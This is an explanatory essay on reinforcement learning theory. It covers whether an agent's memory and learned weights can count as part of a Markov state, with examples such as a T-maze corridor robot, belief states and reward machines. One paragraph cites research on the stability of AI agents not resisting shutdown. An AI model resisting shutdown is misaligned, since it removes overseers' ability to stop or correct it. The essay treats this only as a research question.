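# Whether a reinforcement learning agent's state can include its own internal state, and what fails when it cannot

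## What the assumption says about state, memory and policy

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with agents that act over many steps and receive rewards. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a robot, or a system that holds a conversation. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment (everything outside the agent) changes, and the agent receives an observation and a number, the reward. A good agent collects a lot of reward over the whole run, which sometimes means passing up reward now.

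Textbooks usually describe an agent's behaviour as a policy, a function from states to actions, and assume that the state contains everything relevant to the choice. This assumption is easy to accept for a board game but less obvious for an agent that remembers and learns, because the agent's internal variables affect what it does next, and so what happens next. Can those variables be part of the state? If they cannot, which of the field's results still hold?

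### The Markov decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability $P(s,a,s')$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for that move, and a distribution over starting states. The agent sees the state at every step.

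A state is Markov if, given that state and the current action, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward. A photograph of a chessboard is not quite Markov, because the right to castle depends on whether the king has moved before, so a chess program has to store that fact alongside the positions of the pieces. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that the usual model also assumes that the environment defines the states and the agent observes them directly. The definition of an MDP does not include anything inside the agent, and they complain that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent.

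In general, a policy can depend on the entire history, $(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t)$, and assigns a probability to each action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and uses the same rule at every time step. If it also picks a single action in each state, it is deterministic. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are finitely many stationary deterministic policies, $|A|^{|S|}$ in total, whereas a history-dependent policy needs an entry for every possible history.

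The usual score for a policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted return,

$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\bigr],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the move made at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each later reward once more. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of the field, gives the arithmetic for $\gamma=0.99$: a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the run ends at the next step.

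### Why the assumption is worth having

Under this assumption, an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discounted return always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. The same policy is optimal from every starting state, and no policy that uses the whole history can do better. Abel and colleagues cite Richard Bellman (1957) and David Blackwell (1962) for this theorem, and *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) cites Puterman's textbook.

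The proof is short enough to follow, and it shows exactly where the Markov property does its work. Grand-Clément starts from the Bellman equation,

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\bigr].$$

Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses for $v$ gives results at most $\gamma$ times as far apart as the guesses, so exactly one $v$ solves the equation. Choosing one action that attains the maximum in each state gives a stationary deterministic policy whose value from each state $s$ is $v(s)$.

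A policy that uses the whole history cannot achieve an expected return above $v$. Suppose such a policy acts for one step from $s_t$ and then stops, with a final reward of $\gamma v(s_{t+1})$. The history can affect which action the policy picks, but not the probabilities of the reward and next state that follow, so its expected return is an average of values that are at most $v(s_t)$. Repeating the argument gives the same bound for any number of steps. As that number grows, the weight on the final reward shrinks towards zero, so the policy's expected return without stopping cannot exceed $v(s_t)$ either.

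So memory is worthless to an agent that sees the state of an MDP. A designer can search a finite list of policies and forget about histories. (One can even have a computer check part of this. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) presents a machine-checked proof that an optimal policy exists, but the formalisation assumes from the outset that all policies are stationary, so it leaves out the comparison with rivals that use the history.)

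### What "state" can refer to

The theorem is about an agent that sees the state, but the word "state" often covers several things, to which Murphy gives separate symbols. The environment state $w_t$ consists of the variables outside the agent that, together with the agent's action, determine the probabilities of what happens next. The observation $o_t$ is what the agent receives at one step, and it may reveal only part of $w_t$. The agent state $z_t$ is the memory that the agent carries forward. A fixed function updates it from its old value, the last action and the new observation. The learned parameters $\theta_t$, such as the weights of a neural network, determine how the agent turns its memory into actions. Training changes these parameters, usually more slowly than the agent state changes.

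An MDP assumes that the first three are the same, $w_t=o_t=z_t$, and writes $s_t$ for all of them. If the agent receives only observations and the environment state stays hidden, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent then has to act on the history or on a summary of it, such as the belief state, which is the probability distribution over environment states given the history.

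Writers use "agent state" in different ways, which can mislead readers. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses it for all the data an agent uses to select actions, including network weights. Murphy's narrower usage, which separates memory from learned parameters, is safer here because the question may have a different answer for each.

### A robot in a corridor

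Suppose a robot at the start of a corridor sees a signal, left or right with probability 1/2 each, which then disappears. The robot walks to the far end one step at a time, where it must turn left or right. It receives a reward of 1 if it turns the way the signal showed, and 0 otherwise. The corridor has a fixed length, so discounting can be ignored because it would scale every policy's score by the same factor.

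This is a simplified T-maze, a standard memory test that *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) credits to Bakker (2001). *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) writes the maze as a POMDP, and the corridor can be written the same way. The environment state consists of the rewarded side and the robot's position. The only observations are "signal left", "signal right", "corridor" and "junction".

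Take a policy that uses the current observation alone. At the junction it turns left with some probability $q$. Half the time left is correct and half the time right is, so it earns

$$\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12$$

whatever $q$ may be. Randomising does not help, and neither does a clock, because the step number is the same whichever signal the robot saw. Now give the robot one bit of memory. It sets the bit when it sees the signal, leaves it alone in the corridor, and turns by it at the junction. It earns 1 every time.

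| What the robot's action may depend on | Best expected reward |
|---|---|
| Environment state (rewarded side and position) | 1 |
| Current observation | 1/2 |
| Current observation and step number | 1/2 |
| Current observation and one remembered bit | 1 |
| Full history | 1 |

None of this contradicts the theorem, since a robot that saw the environment state could follow a stationary deterministic policy and earn 1. But "junction" is an observation, and it lacks the Markov property. Given "junction" and a left turn, the chance of reward is 1/2, but given the first observation as well, it is 0 or 1. The guarantee about starting states also fails. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that a POMDP need not have a stationary policy that is best for every environment state at once. In the corridor, "always left" is best when the rewarded side is left and useless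 when it is right.

The robot must keep the bit while it moves down the corridor, even though every step is the same step forward whatever the signal was. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, distinguish the information an agent needs for its current action from the information it must keep because no later observation will provide it in time. In one of their tasks, a robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to place it in, then waits. While it waits, it needs neither bit for its current action but must remember both. After the grasp it needs to remember only one, and after the placement none.

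The best behaviour also depends on how good the agent's memory is, so even a complete description of the maze is not enough to determine it. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), simulated agents in a T-maze had to make a detour if they wanted to look at an object before choosing an end. Agents with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the correct end. Agents with a 40% chance of losing the memory learned to collect more observations of the object, and those with a 70% chance learned to go back and check again. Agents with no memory skipped the detour and guessed.

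The figure of 1/2 holds for a corridor too narrow for the robot to record the signal in its position. In a wide corridor, the robot could hug the left wall after a left signal, then use its position at the junction to decide where to turn. A policy that uses only the current observation would then earn 1, because the bit would be stored in the world instead of in the robot. Li and colleagues warn that a policy in their own experiments can similarly encode what it needs in the robot's pose.

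### The environment alone and the joint process

An agent with memory also causes problems for someone observing the environment from outside. In a slightly changed version of the corridor, the signal is a lamp that goes out after one step, and no reward depends on it. The environment's state then need not record which lamp was lit, and at the far end it is "junction, lamp out". Given that state and the action "turn left", the robot ends up in the left arm regardless of what happened earlier, so the environment satisfies the Markov property that an MDP requires.

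Now let a robot act in it that remembers the lamp and turns towards the side where it was lit. An onlooker who knows only "junction, lamp out" should give each arm a probability of 1/2. An onlooker who also saw the lamp can name the arm with certainty. The past does add something, and the sequence of environment states, taken alone, is not Markov. (In the original corridor the problem does not arise. There the reward depends on the signal, so the environment state has to keep the rewarded side, and the robot's bit merely copies it. The property fails when the agent remembers something that the environment has dropped.)

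Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014), in *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, give the example of a robot whose response to the same obstacle depends on its internal state. If that state was "safe", the robot switches to "attentive" and keeps its direction. If it was already "attentive", the robot switches to "alert" and turns left or right with equal probability.

Their remedy is to track both parts together. The joint process, formed by the environment state $w$ and the agent state $z$, is Markov again, with transition probabilities

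$$\Pr(w',z'\mid w,z)=\sum_{a,o}\pi(a\mid z)\;\alpha(w'\mid w,a)\;\beta(o\mid w')\;\varphi(z'\mid z,o).$$

Read from left to right, the terms describe the agent choosing an action based on its memory, the environment moving to a new state, that state producing an observation, and the agent updating its memory. Only the present pair $(w,z)$ appears to the right of the conditioning bar.

For the joint process to be Markov, the policy $\pi$ and the update rule $\varphi$ have to stay fixed, which they do not in an agent that is still learning. Even then, the agent may not see the whole joint state. The robot reads $z$ but never $w$, whereas the optimal-policy theorem requires an agent that can condition its action on the whole state. Much of the disagreement over internal state is about how much this limitation matters.

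### Three things "all internal state" can mean

On the mildest reading, an agent's internal state is the contents of its memory, such as the corridor robot's bit or the words "safe" and "attentive" in the obstacle example. These are ordinary variables that are stored inside the agent, and the agent can read them.

A more demanding reading adds the learned parameters and the rule that changes them. Lu and colleagues work through a simplified version of DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play arcade games from images of the screen. It chooses actions based on the last few images, but it also carries its network weights and a store of past experience. During training, the same images can later lead to a different action because the weights have changed. The policy is therefore not stationary as a function of the images alone, but it is stationary as a function of the images and the weights,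 because the rule for turning the two into action probabilities never changes. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) also includes a simpler learner's table of action values and visit counts in the agent state. The corridor robot would need such parameters if nobody had told it what the signal meant, because it would have to learn the meaning over many runs and retain it after the bit from each run was gone.

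Finally, "all internal state" might include the policy itself. Learned parameters are numbers that a fixed rule outside the state turns into actions, whereas the policy is the complete function, including that rule. If the state contains the policy, the function has itself among its inputs. The corridor robot would then choose a turn based on its position, its bit, and which way it turns at junctions. This matters little when only walls surround the robot, but it matters if someone at the far end has placed the reward according to a prediction of what the robot will do.

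The answer may differ for each reading, and a yes for memory contents does not settle the case of the policy. Researchers have taken four views of the matter:

- The state can always be enlarged: whatever turns out to matter, inside the agent or outside it, one adds to the state until the Markov property holds.
- Policies must be written for the memory the agent has, because an agent cannot condition its actions on variables that it does not store or observe.
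- An agent inside its world cannot hold the full state, since it is itself one part of what it would have to represent.
- The line between agent and environment is a modelling choice, so whether a variable counts as "internal" depends on where the modeller draws it.

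## The view that the state can always be enlarged

On the view that the state can always be enlarged, every failure of the Markov property means that the modeller has left out a variable. If something in the past still matters, the modeller can add it to the state, just as a chess programmer stores whether each side still has the right to castle. The missing variable can be in the world, in the agent's memory or among its learned weights. On this view, the assumption that the state contains everything relevant excludes nothing. It is a test of whether a description is complete, and a modeller can repair any description that fails.

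The view is strong, mainly because a repair is always available. The known repairs differ in how much they store and how much the agent must know beforehand.

### The whole history

The simplest repair is to store everything. After $t$ observations the state is the history

$$h_t=(o_1,a_1,o_2,a_2,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t).$$

When the agent acts again, the next state is this list with one action and one observation added at the end. The past cannot improve a prediction made from $h_t$, because $h_t$ already contains it. So a POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are histories, and the reward for action $a$ after history $h$ is the expected reward given both. (There is one proviso. The history and the action must fix the probabilities of the next observation whatever policy the agent follows, and an environment that reacts to the policy itself breaks this.)

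The optimal-policy theorem was about finitely many states, and there are infinitely many histories. The contraction argument still gives the Bellman equation exactly one bounded solution, as long as rewards are bounded, the number of actions is finite and $\gamma$ is below 1. Some deterministic rule from histories to actions is therefore optimal, and it counts as stationary because the length of the history gives the time step. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, rely on the same uniqueness result for a process whose states include a list of unlimited length.

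The agent's own actions have to be in the list. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example from Singh and colleagues (1994) with two states that look identical. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and earns $r$, while the other action leaves it where it is and costs $r$. The action that works in one state fails in the other. The observations are useless here, but an agent that remembers its last action can simply alternate. At worst it loses $r$ on the first step and gains $r$ on every step after that, for a return of

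$$-r+\gamma r+\gamma^2 r+\cdots=\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}-r.$$

An agent that saw the state would get $r/(1-\gamma)$, which is only $2r$ more.

### The belief state

Most of a history is usually irrelevant. In the two-state example, the agent knows which state it is in after its first action, regardless of where it started, so it can ignore everything before its last action. The belief state keeps only the relevant information, which is the probability of each environment state given the history.

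Suppose the agent has belief $b$, takes action $a$ and then observes $o$. In the notation used for the joint process, with $\alpha$ for the environment's transition probabilities and $\beta$ for the probabilities of observations, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(w')=\frac{\beta(o\mid w')\sum_{w}\alpha(w'\mid w,a)\,b(w)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}.$$

The sum uses the old belief to calculate the probability of each environment state after the action. The factor in front of it gives more weight to the environment states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

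Take the corridor robot again, but suppose that the signal is now a sound from the rewarded side. The robot's microphone places the sound correctly 85% of the time, and the robot may stay at the start and listen as often as it likes. Before listening, its belief in "left" is 0.5. If it hears "left", the belief becomes

$$\frac{0.85\times0.5}{0.85\times0.5+0.15\times0.5}=0.85.$$

A second "left" raises it to

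$$\frac{0.85\times0.85}{0.85\times0.85+0.15\times0.15}=\frac{0.7225}{0.745}\approx0.97.$$

If the second sound had seemed to come from the right, the belief would have gone back to 0.5.

The belief depends only on the difference between the number of "left" and "right" sounds. Each "left" multiplies the odds by 17/3 and each "right" divides them by the same amount, so the order doesn't matter. Ten sounds can arrive in 1,024 different sequences, but these lead to only 11 beliefs.

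The belief also tells the robot when to stop, and this is less obvious than it looks. Listening exactly twice is no better than listening once. The two sounds agree and are right 72.25% of the time, and they disagree 25.5% of the time, when the robot has to guess, so it is right 85% of the time overall. If it listens until one side leads by two, it is right 97% of the time and needs about 2.7 sounds on average. (This ignores discounting, which would put a price on waiting.)

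An agent's belief about the state does not always become more certain over time. Spaan describes a robot in a circular corridor of 26 cells with three identical doors. Its sensor tells door from corridor correctly with probability 0.9, and each forward move takes it three, four or five cells. After one move and a "door" reading, the robot is fairly sure it is at a door but cannot tell which one. After a second move and another "door" reading, it can tell which one because of how the doors are spaced. After a third move and a "corridor" reading, its belief spreads out over more cells again.

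The belief is itself a Markov state, because the current belief and action determine the expected reward and the probability of each next observation, and together with that observation they determine the next belief. Spaan notes that an agent with the full history could do no better than one that keeps only the belief. If the environment has $N$ states, the belief can be stored as $N-1$ numbers, however long the run has been.

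### The information state

The listening robot does not even need to store probabilities, since it could count "left" sounds, subtract "right" ones and act on the difference. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give two conditions under which a memory of this kind is good enough, and call a memory that meets them an information state. The agent state $z_t$ is an information state if, for every history and every action,

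$$\mathbb{E}[r_t\mid h_t,a_t]=\mathbb{E}[r_t\mid z_t,a_t]$$

and

$$\Pr(z_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=\Pr(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t).$$

The first condition concerns the agent's next reward. An action that earns no reward now may lead to one later, so the second condition requires the memory to predict its own next value as well as the full history would. The second condition is too weak alone, because a memory that always holds the number 7 predicts itself perfectly but is useless to the agent.

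Given both conditions, Sinha and Mahajan state that the agent loses no value by acting on $z$ alone. It can solve the Bellman equation over memory values,

$$V(z)=\max_a\Bigl[r(z,a)+\gamma\sum_{z'}P(z'\mid z,a)\,V(z')\Bigr],$$

where $r(z,a)$ is the expected reward and $P(z'\mid z,a)$ the probability of the next memory value. Choosing a maximising action for each $z$ then gives a policy as good as the best policy on full histories. The argument that made memory worthless in an ordinary MDP carries over, because nothing else that a rival remembers can change the expected reward or the probabilities of the next $z$ once it has chosen an action.

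The full history and the belief state both satisfy the conditions, and so does the listening robot's running count combined with its position. The conditions are sufficient for losing no reward, but they are not necessary. In the original corridor, the robot can earn the full reward of 1 using one remembered bit and the current observation. This pair is not an information state, because "corridor" does not reveal how far away the junction is, so the robot cannot predict from the pair whether the next observation will be "junction". Adding the step number would make that prediction possible, but the robot does not need it because it walks forward in either case.

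The central theorem of the enlarging view is that, for any POMDP, the agent could remember something that restores the Markov property without losing reward. A particular agent may not remember it, and agent states that fail the conditions need a different theory.

### Why randomising does not help an agent that remembers everything

Randomising its actions never helps an agent with perfect recall, even if the agent cannot see the environment state. Its history grows at every step, so it never meets the same history twice in one run. It therefore makes the random choice for each history at most once, and could make all these choices before the run. This means the randomised policy is equivalent to picking a deterministic policy at random. Its expected reward is a weighted average of the deterministic policies' expected rewards, so at least one deterministic policy must do at least as well.

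Sinha and Mahajan sketch this argument in the language of game theory, where the equivalence between tossing on the spot and tossing in advance is part of Kuhn's theorem. The numbers for the listening robot are simple. If it reaches the junction with a belief of 0.85 in "left" and turns left with probability $q$, it expects

$$0.85q+0.15(1-q)=0.15+0.7q,$$

which is largest at $q=1$.

The result requires perfect recall. An agent that forgets can reach the same memory state twice and toss a coin each time, whereas a single toss made in advance would commit it to the same action both times. The result also applies only to a single agent that maximises expected reward without side constraints. With a constraint, such as a rule that the agent may turn left in at most half its runs, the best permitted policy could be a mixture.

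### Goals that depend on the past

So far the reward has depended on the environment's present state, even when the agent could not see that state. In some tasks, the reward also depends on past events. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), a robot should bring coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the same delivery is sometimes rewarded and sometimes not. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) gives a simpler example, in which the agent is rewarded only the first time a condition holds.

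In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who knows which behaviour she wants and must convey it through a reward function that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. She may describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. Abel and colleagues prove that, when the state is fixed, each of these kinds includes tasks that no such reward function can convey.

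The paper's main example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this: action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. Suppose some reward function makes both policies optimal. Then both actions are optimal in each state, because each is taken there by one of the two policies. Any policy that takes an optimal action in every state is optimal, so the two policies that repeat the same action are optimal too. The reward function cannot make the right choice in one state depend on the choice made in the other. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's square. No reward function on squares and moves makes the four constant policies optimal without making other policies optimal too.

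A defender of this view can reply that enlarging the state makes both tasks expressible. Suppose the first task runs for two steps and the state includes a bit that records the first action. If the agent gets a reward of 1 when its second action differs from that bit, then of the four original policies, exactly the two acceptable ones earn the reward. On the grid, the designer can add the agent's previous move to the state and reward the agent for repeating it. Both tasks were inexpressible only because the original state left out something the task refers to.

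Reward machines make this repair systematic. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines one as a finite automaton that runs alongside the environment, changes state when certain events occur and supplies the reward. In one example, a robot must take coffee to an office without stepping on decorations. The machine starts in $u_0$ and moves to $u_1$ when the robot picks up the coffee. If the robot reaches the office while the machine is in $u_1$, it receives a reward of 1 and the run ends, but it receives no reward if the machine is still in $u_0$. Stepping on a decoration ends the run without reward.

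The reward for entering the office depends on history if the state is only the robot's square, but it is Markov if the state also includes the machine's state. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that the combined process is an ordinary MDP in which every policy earns the same expected return as in the original task. The idea predates their work. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) credits the translation to Bacchus and colleagues (1996) and notes that a stationary policy on the larger state is also a non-stationary policy on the smaller one. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) proves the equivalence for rewards that a designer writes as logical formulas about the past, with one automaton for each formula.

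Because a reward machine is finite, there are things it cannot track. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of counting how often the agent has visited a state when the count has no limit. A designer who knows the limit can build a machine with enough states to count up to it, as *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) notes, but a single specification that covers every limit needs a formalism with variables.

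Varricchione and colleagues add a stack instead, a list on which the machine can write and erase only at the top. In one of their tasks, the agent has to find treasure in a maze and leave by exactly the route it came in on. The machine writes down each move on the way in and erases it on the way out. With four directions and up to 20 moves, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks, and the enlarged state needs a different value for each. Yet the agent can act optimally by reading only the top entry, which gives the next step of the way back, so it has just five cases to distinguish (four directions or an empty stack). The rest of the list still has to exist somewhere, because it determines what the next top entry will be. The policy can therefore need to read far less than the state must contain.

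### Learned parameters as part of the state

If task progress can go into the state, so can the weights of a neural network. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that does not resist shutdown in one environment will also not resist it in a similar one. Their proofs are about fixed policies in MDPs, but an agent that keeps learning after deployment does not have a fixed policy on the environment's states. They say the Markov property returns if the modeller includes the changes to the policy in the state.

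To enlarge the state, the modeller splits each environment state into many copies, one for every setting of the adjustable weights. Suppose the agent is in environment state $s$ with weights $\theta$, takes an action, arrives in $s'$ and updates its weights to $\theta'$. In the enlarged model, this is one transition from $(s,\theta)$ to $(s',\theta')$. The learner's policy is stationary as a function of these pairs, just as DQN's policy was stationary as a function of images and weights.

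Gunter and colleagues write that an agent with $n$ adjustable 16-bit neurons would need $16^n$ copies of each state. That is a slip. A 16-bit number has $2^{16}=65{,}536$ possible values, so $n$ of them have

$$(2^{16})^n=2^{16n}$$

joint settings, while $16^n=2^{4n}$ would be right for 4-bit numbers. For two numbers the difference is between 256 copies and about 4.3 billion. For a million of them, the correct figure has about 4.8 million digits. Their argument needs only that the number is finite, so it survives the correction, although "dramatically increase", which is how they describe the growth in the number of states, becomes rather an understatement.

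The state may need to include more than the weights, because it must contain everything that affects the next update. For DQN that includes the store of past experience, and many training methods also keep running averages of earlier updates. In principle, a modeller can add all these numbers to the state, because the computer already stores them.

There is a subtler limit on what the construction achieves. It turns the learner and its environment into a Markov process, so one can ask how likely the learner is to end up in a given condition, which is what Gunter and colleagues want to know about shutdown. The optimal-policy theorem is much less informative here. It compares the learner's rule with every other rule on the pair $(s,\theta)$, including rules that ignore $\theta$ and take the best action in $s$ from the first step. If the weights affect neither the rewards nor what happens in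 the environment except through the agent's actions, one of those rules is optimal. The theorem then recommends that the agent already know what it was supposed to learn. (Putting the policy itself into the state raises further problems.)

### What the larger state costs

Each construction so far has a drawback, and the most obvious is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With $|O|$ observations and $|A|$ actions, there are $|O|^t|A|^{t-1}$ possible histories after $t$ observations. Two of each give 524,288 histories after ten observations and about 550 billion after twenty. A worse problem for a learner is that no history recurs within a run. An agent usually learns the value of an action by trying it repeatedly in the same state, but if the state is the history, it can't return to that state unless a later run reproduces the history exactly.

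Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reports how the size of the state affects learning in the worst case. To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, with high probability, an agent needs a number of runs that grows as

$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the length of a run. No algorithm can do better on every problem. One extra bit in the state doubles $S$ and with it the number of runs in this guarantee, and ten extra bits multiply the number by 1,024.

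This is a worst case, and defenders of large states can point to problems with a simpler underlying structure. A camera image of a robot arm has millions of pixels, yet only the positions of the arm and the object may matter. Steier covers models in which each observation reveals one of a small number $m$ of underlying states. In these models, the number of runs needed grows with $m$ and does not depend on the number of possible images. Gunter and colleagues similarly note that in their own very large state spaces, most settings of the memory may be unreachable by any possible history. They also concede that proving a policy near-optimal in such a large space will be extremely difficult in all but the most constrained cases.

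Belief states avoid the growth, but the agent must already know the transition and observation probabilities to apply Bayes' rule. Sinha and Mahajan conclude that an agent can't use a belief-state policy if it has to learn without a model, which is the usual situation in reinforcement learning.

Even here, the modeller can enlarge the state again. Gunter and colleagues suggest that if an agent does not know whether some transition has probability 0.5 or 0.6, the modeller can combine two copies of the environment into a larger one, with one copy for each value. Uncertainty about the model then becomes uncertainty about which copy the agent is in, which Bayes' rule handles like any other uncertainty about the state. If the agent initially considers both copies equally likely and sees the transition happen once, its belief in 0.6 rises from 0.5 to $0.6/1.1$, or about 0.55. This works provided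 that the true environment is among the copies, and the number of copies multiplies with each additional uncertainty.

Reward machines have a similar problem, because someone has to know which facts about the past the reward depends on before adding them to the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* objects that designers usually add these facts in advance, with full knowledge of the model and the reward, which does not help an agent that knows neither. In the paper's algorithms, the agent learns an automaton from experience and adds the automaton's state to its own. Enlarging the state then becomes part of the learning problem, but the agent still has to discover what is missing.

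Finally, suppose the agent knows the model perfectly and only has to compute what to do. A plan can be written as a tree that gives a first action, then a next action for each possible observation, and so on. With two actions and two observations, there are 8 plans for two steps, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and about 2.1 billion for five. Some algorithms avoid most of this enumeration. Spaan explains that a finite set of vectors can represent the value of every belief, but that exact solution is typically feasible only for small problems.

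Complexity theory suggests that better programming will not change this. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that exact planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon no longer than the number of states. It is therefore as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that such problems can take exponential time. Planning in an MDP whose states can be listed takes only polynomial time. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999) that planning in a POMDP over an infinite horizon is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary POMDP has a policy that beats a given target.

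Undecidability is less damaging than it sounds, at least when the agent discounts future rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, everything after step 459 contributes less than 1% of the largest possible return. A planner can therefore ignore later steps and, given enough time, find a policy that falls short of the optimal one by less than 1% of that largest return. In practice, there are far too many 459-step branching plans to enumerate.

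None of these drawbacks refutes the claim that the state can always be enlarged. Acting well with poor sensors is hard however the problem is formulated. But knowing that an optimal policy exists is less reassuring than textbooks suggest if the agent can neither store the policy's inputs nor compute the policy.

### The charge of triviality

A critic can also object that a claim which survives every possible case has no content. There is a short argument for this. Take any deterministic policy $\pi$ on full histories, however silly, and define the reward

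$$r(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Following $\pi$ earns 1 at every step, the most that any policy can earn, and the first departure from it loses reward, so $\pi$ is optimal. A corridor robot that always turns away from the signal maximises a reward of this kind, and so does one that turns left on prime-numbered steps. If the reward is 0 everywhere, a policy that tosses coins is also optimal, as is every other policy. Every agent therefore acts optimally in some MDP, so saying this about a particular agent gives no information about it.

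The argument is correct, but it assumes that the state may be as large as the whole history and that the reward may be any function of the state. Without the first assumption, the claim can be false. If the state is only the robot's current observation, the argument still works for a robot that always turns left at the junction, but it fails for one that turns left or right depending on a signal it saw earlier. No reward on observations and actions can make that behaviour strictly better than every alternative, because for any such reward, some policy that treats all junctions alike does at least as well.

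Abel and colleagues work under this kind of restriction. They anticipate the objection that rewards could depend on history, and answer that they take the environment's states and actions as given, and that a history-based reward raises the question of whether the state should change as well. With the state fixed, one can test whether any reward function expresses a given task. Their algorithms do this in polynomial time for finite environments, and construct a suitable reward function if one exists. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond counter-examples and derives necessary and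 sufficient conditions for a Markovian reward to express several ways of ranking policies.

A designer's claim that a reward function captures what she wants can also be false when the same function must work across a range of environments. Abel and colleagues show that a task may be expressible in each of two environments separately, even though no single reward function expresses it in both.

Limits on size work in a similar way. A reward machine with finitely many states can express tasks that depend on regular patterns in the past, meaning those a finite automaton can recognise. With one stack, it can also express the maze task. Varricchione and colleagues compare these machines with a rival design that uses counters, and point out that a machine with two or more unlimited counters is as powerful as a general-purpose computer. With such a machine, the triviality charge is nearly true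 again, since the state can track any feature of the past that a program could compute. In the corridor, no behaviour could falsify the claim that the robot is optimal for some reward on its history. But if the robot turned both ways at the junction with the bit unchanged, it would not be uniquely optimal for any reward on its current observation and one remembered bit.

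## The view that policies must be written for the memory the agent has

Enlarging the state always gives the agent more to remember. An engineer often can't do this, because the robot's memory has a fixed size and nobody knows the transition probabilities that a belief state requires. On the view that policies must be written for the memory the agent has, the engineer should take that memory as given and look for the policy that gets the most reward with it. A policy that uses the full history might well get more reward, but the robot couldn't carry it out.

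Many results that hold for MDPs then no longer apply. The best policy may have to change over time or choose randomly between actions, and a standard learning algorithm can end up with a good or a terrible policy depending on how the agent explored.

### The update rule and the kinds of policy

Sinha and Mahajan write the update rule for the agent's memory as

$$z_{t+1}=\varphi(z_t,a_t,o_{t+1}).$$

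The agent chooses its action from $z$ alone, so even the current observation can affect the action only if $\varphi$ copies it into $z$. DQN's last few images, the internal activations of a recurrent neural network, and the belief state can all serve as $z$. Updating the belief state requires the environment's probabilities, but the other two work without a model, so an agent can use them while it is still learning.

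Sinha and Mahajan ask when an agent loses nothing by acting on its memory. One answer is that this holds when the memory meets the conditions for an information state. They also ask the much harder questions of which policy is best for a given update rule and which update rule is best for a memory of a given size.

A policy on $z$ can be stationary or time-varying, and it can be deterministic or random. If $z$ is an information state, the best policy of each kind earns as much as the best policy on the full history. Otherwise the best achievable returns line up as

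$$J_{\text{stationary, deterministic}}\le J_{\text{stationary, random}}\le J_{\text{time-varying}}\le J_{\text{history}},$$

and any of these gaps can be real. Sinha and Mahajan credit Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) with the first report that a time-varying policy can beat every stationary one, and that a random stationary policy can beat every deterministic one.

The two-state example that Spaan takes from Singh and colleagues shows both effects. The action that earns $r$ in one state earns $-r$ in the other, and the agent changes state only when it succeeds. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, and $\gamma=0.9$. An agent with no memory that always takes the same action gets stuck after at most one success and earns $-9r$ on average. If it instead tosses a fair coin at every step, it earns 0 on average. An agent that has a clock and alternates between the actions fails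 at most once and earns $9r$ on average.

### When the best policy changes over time

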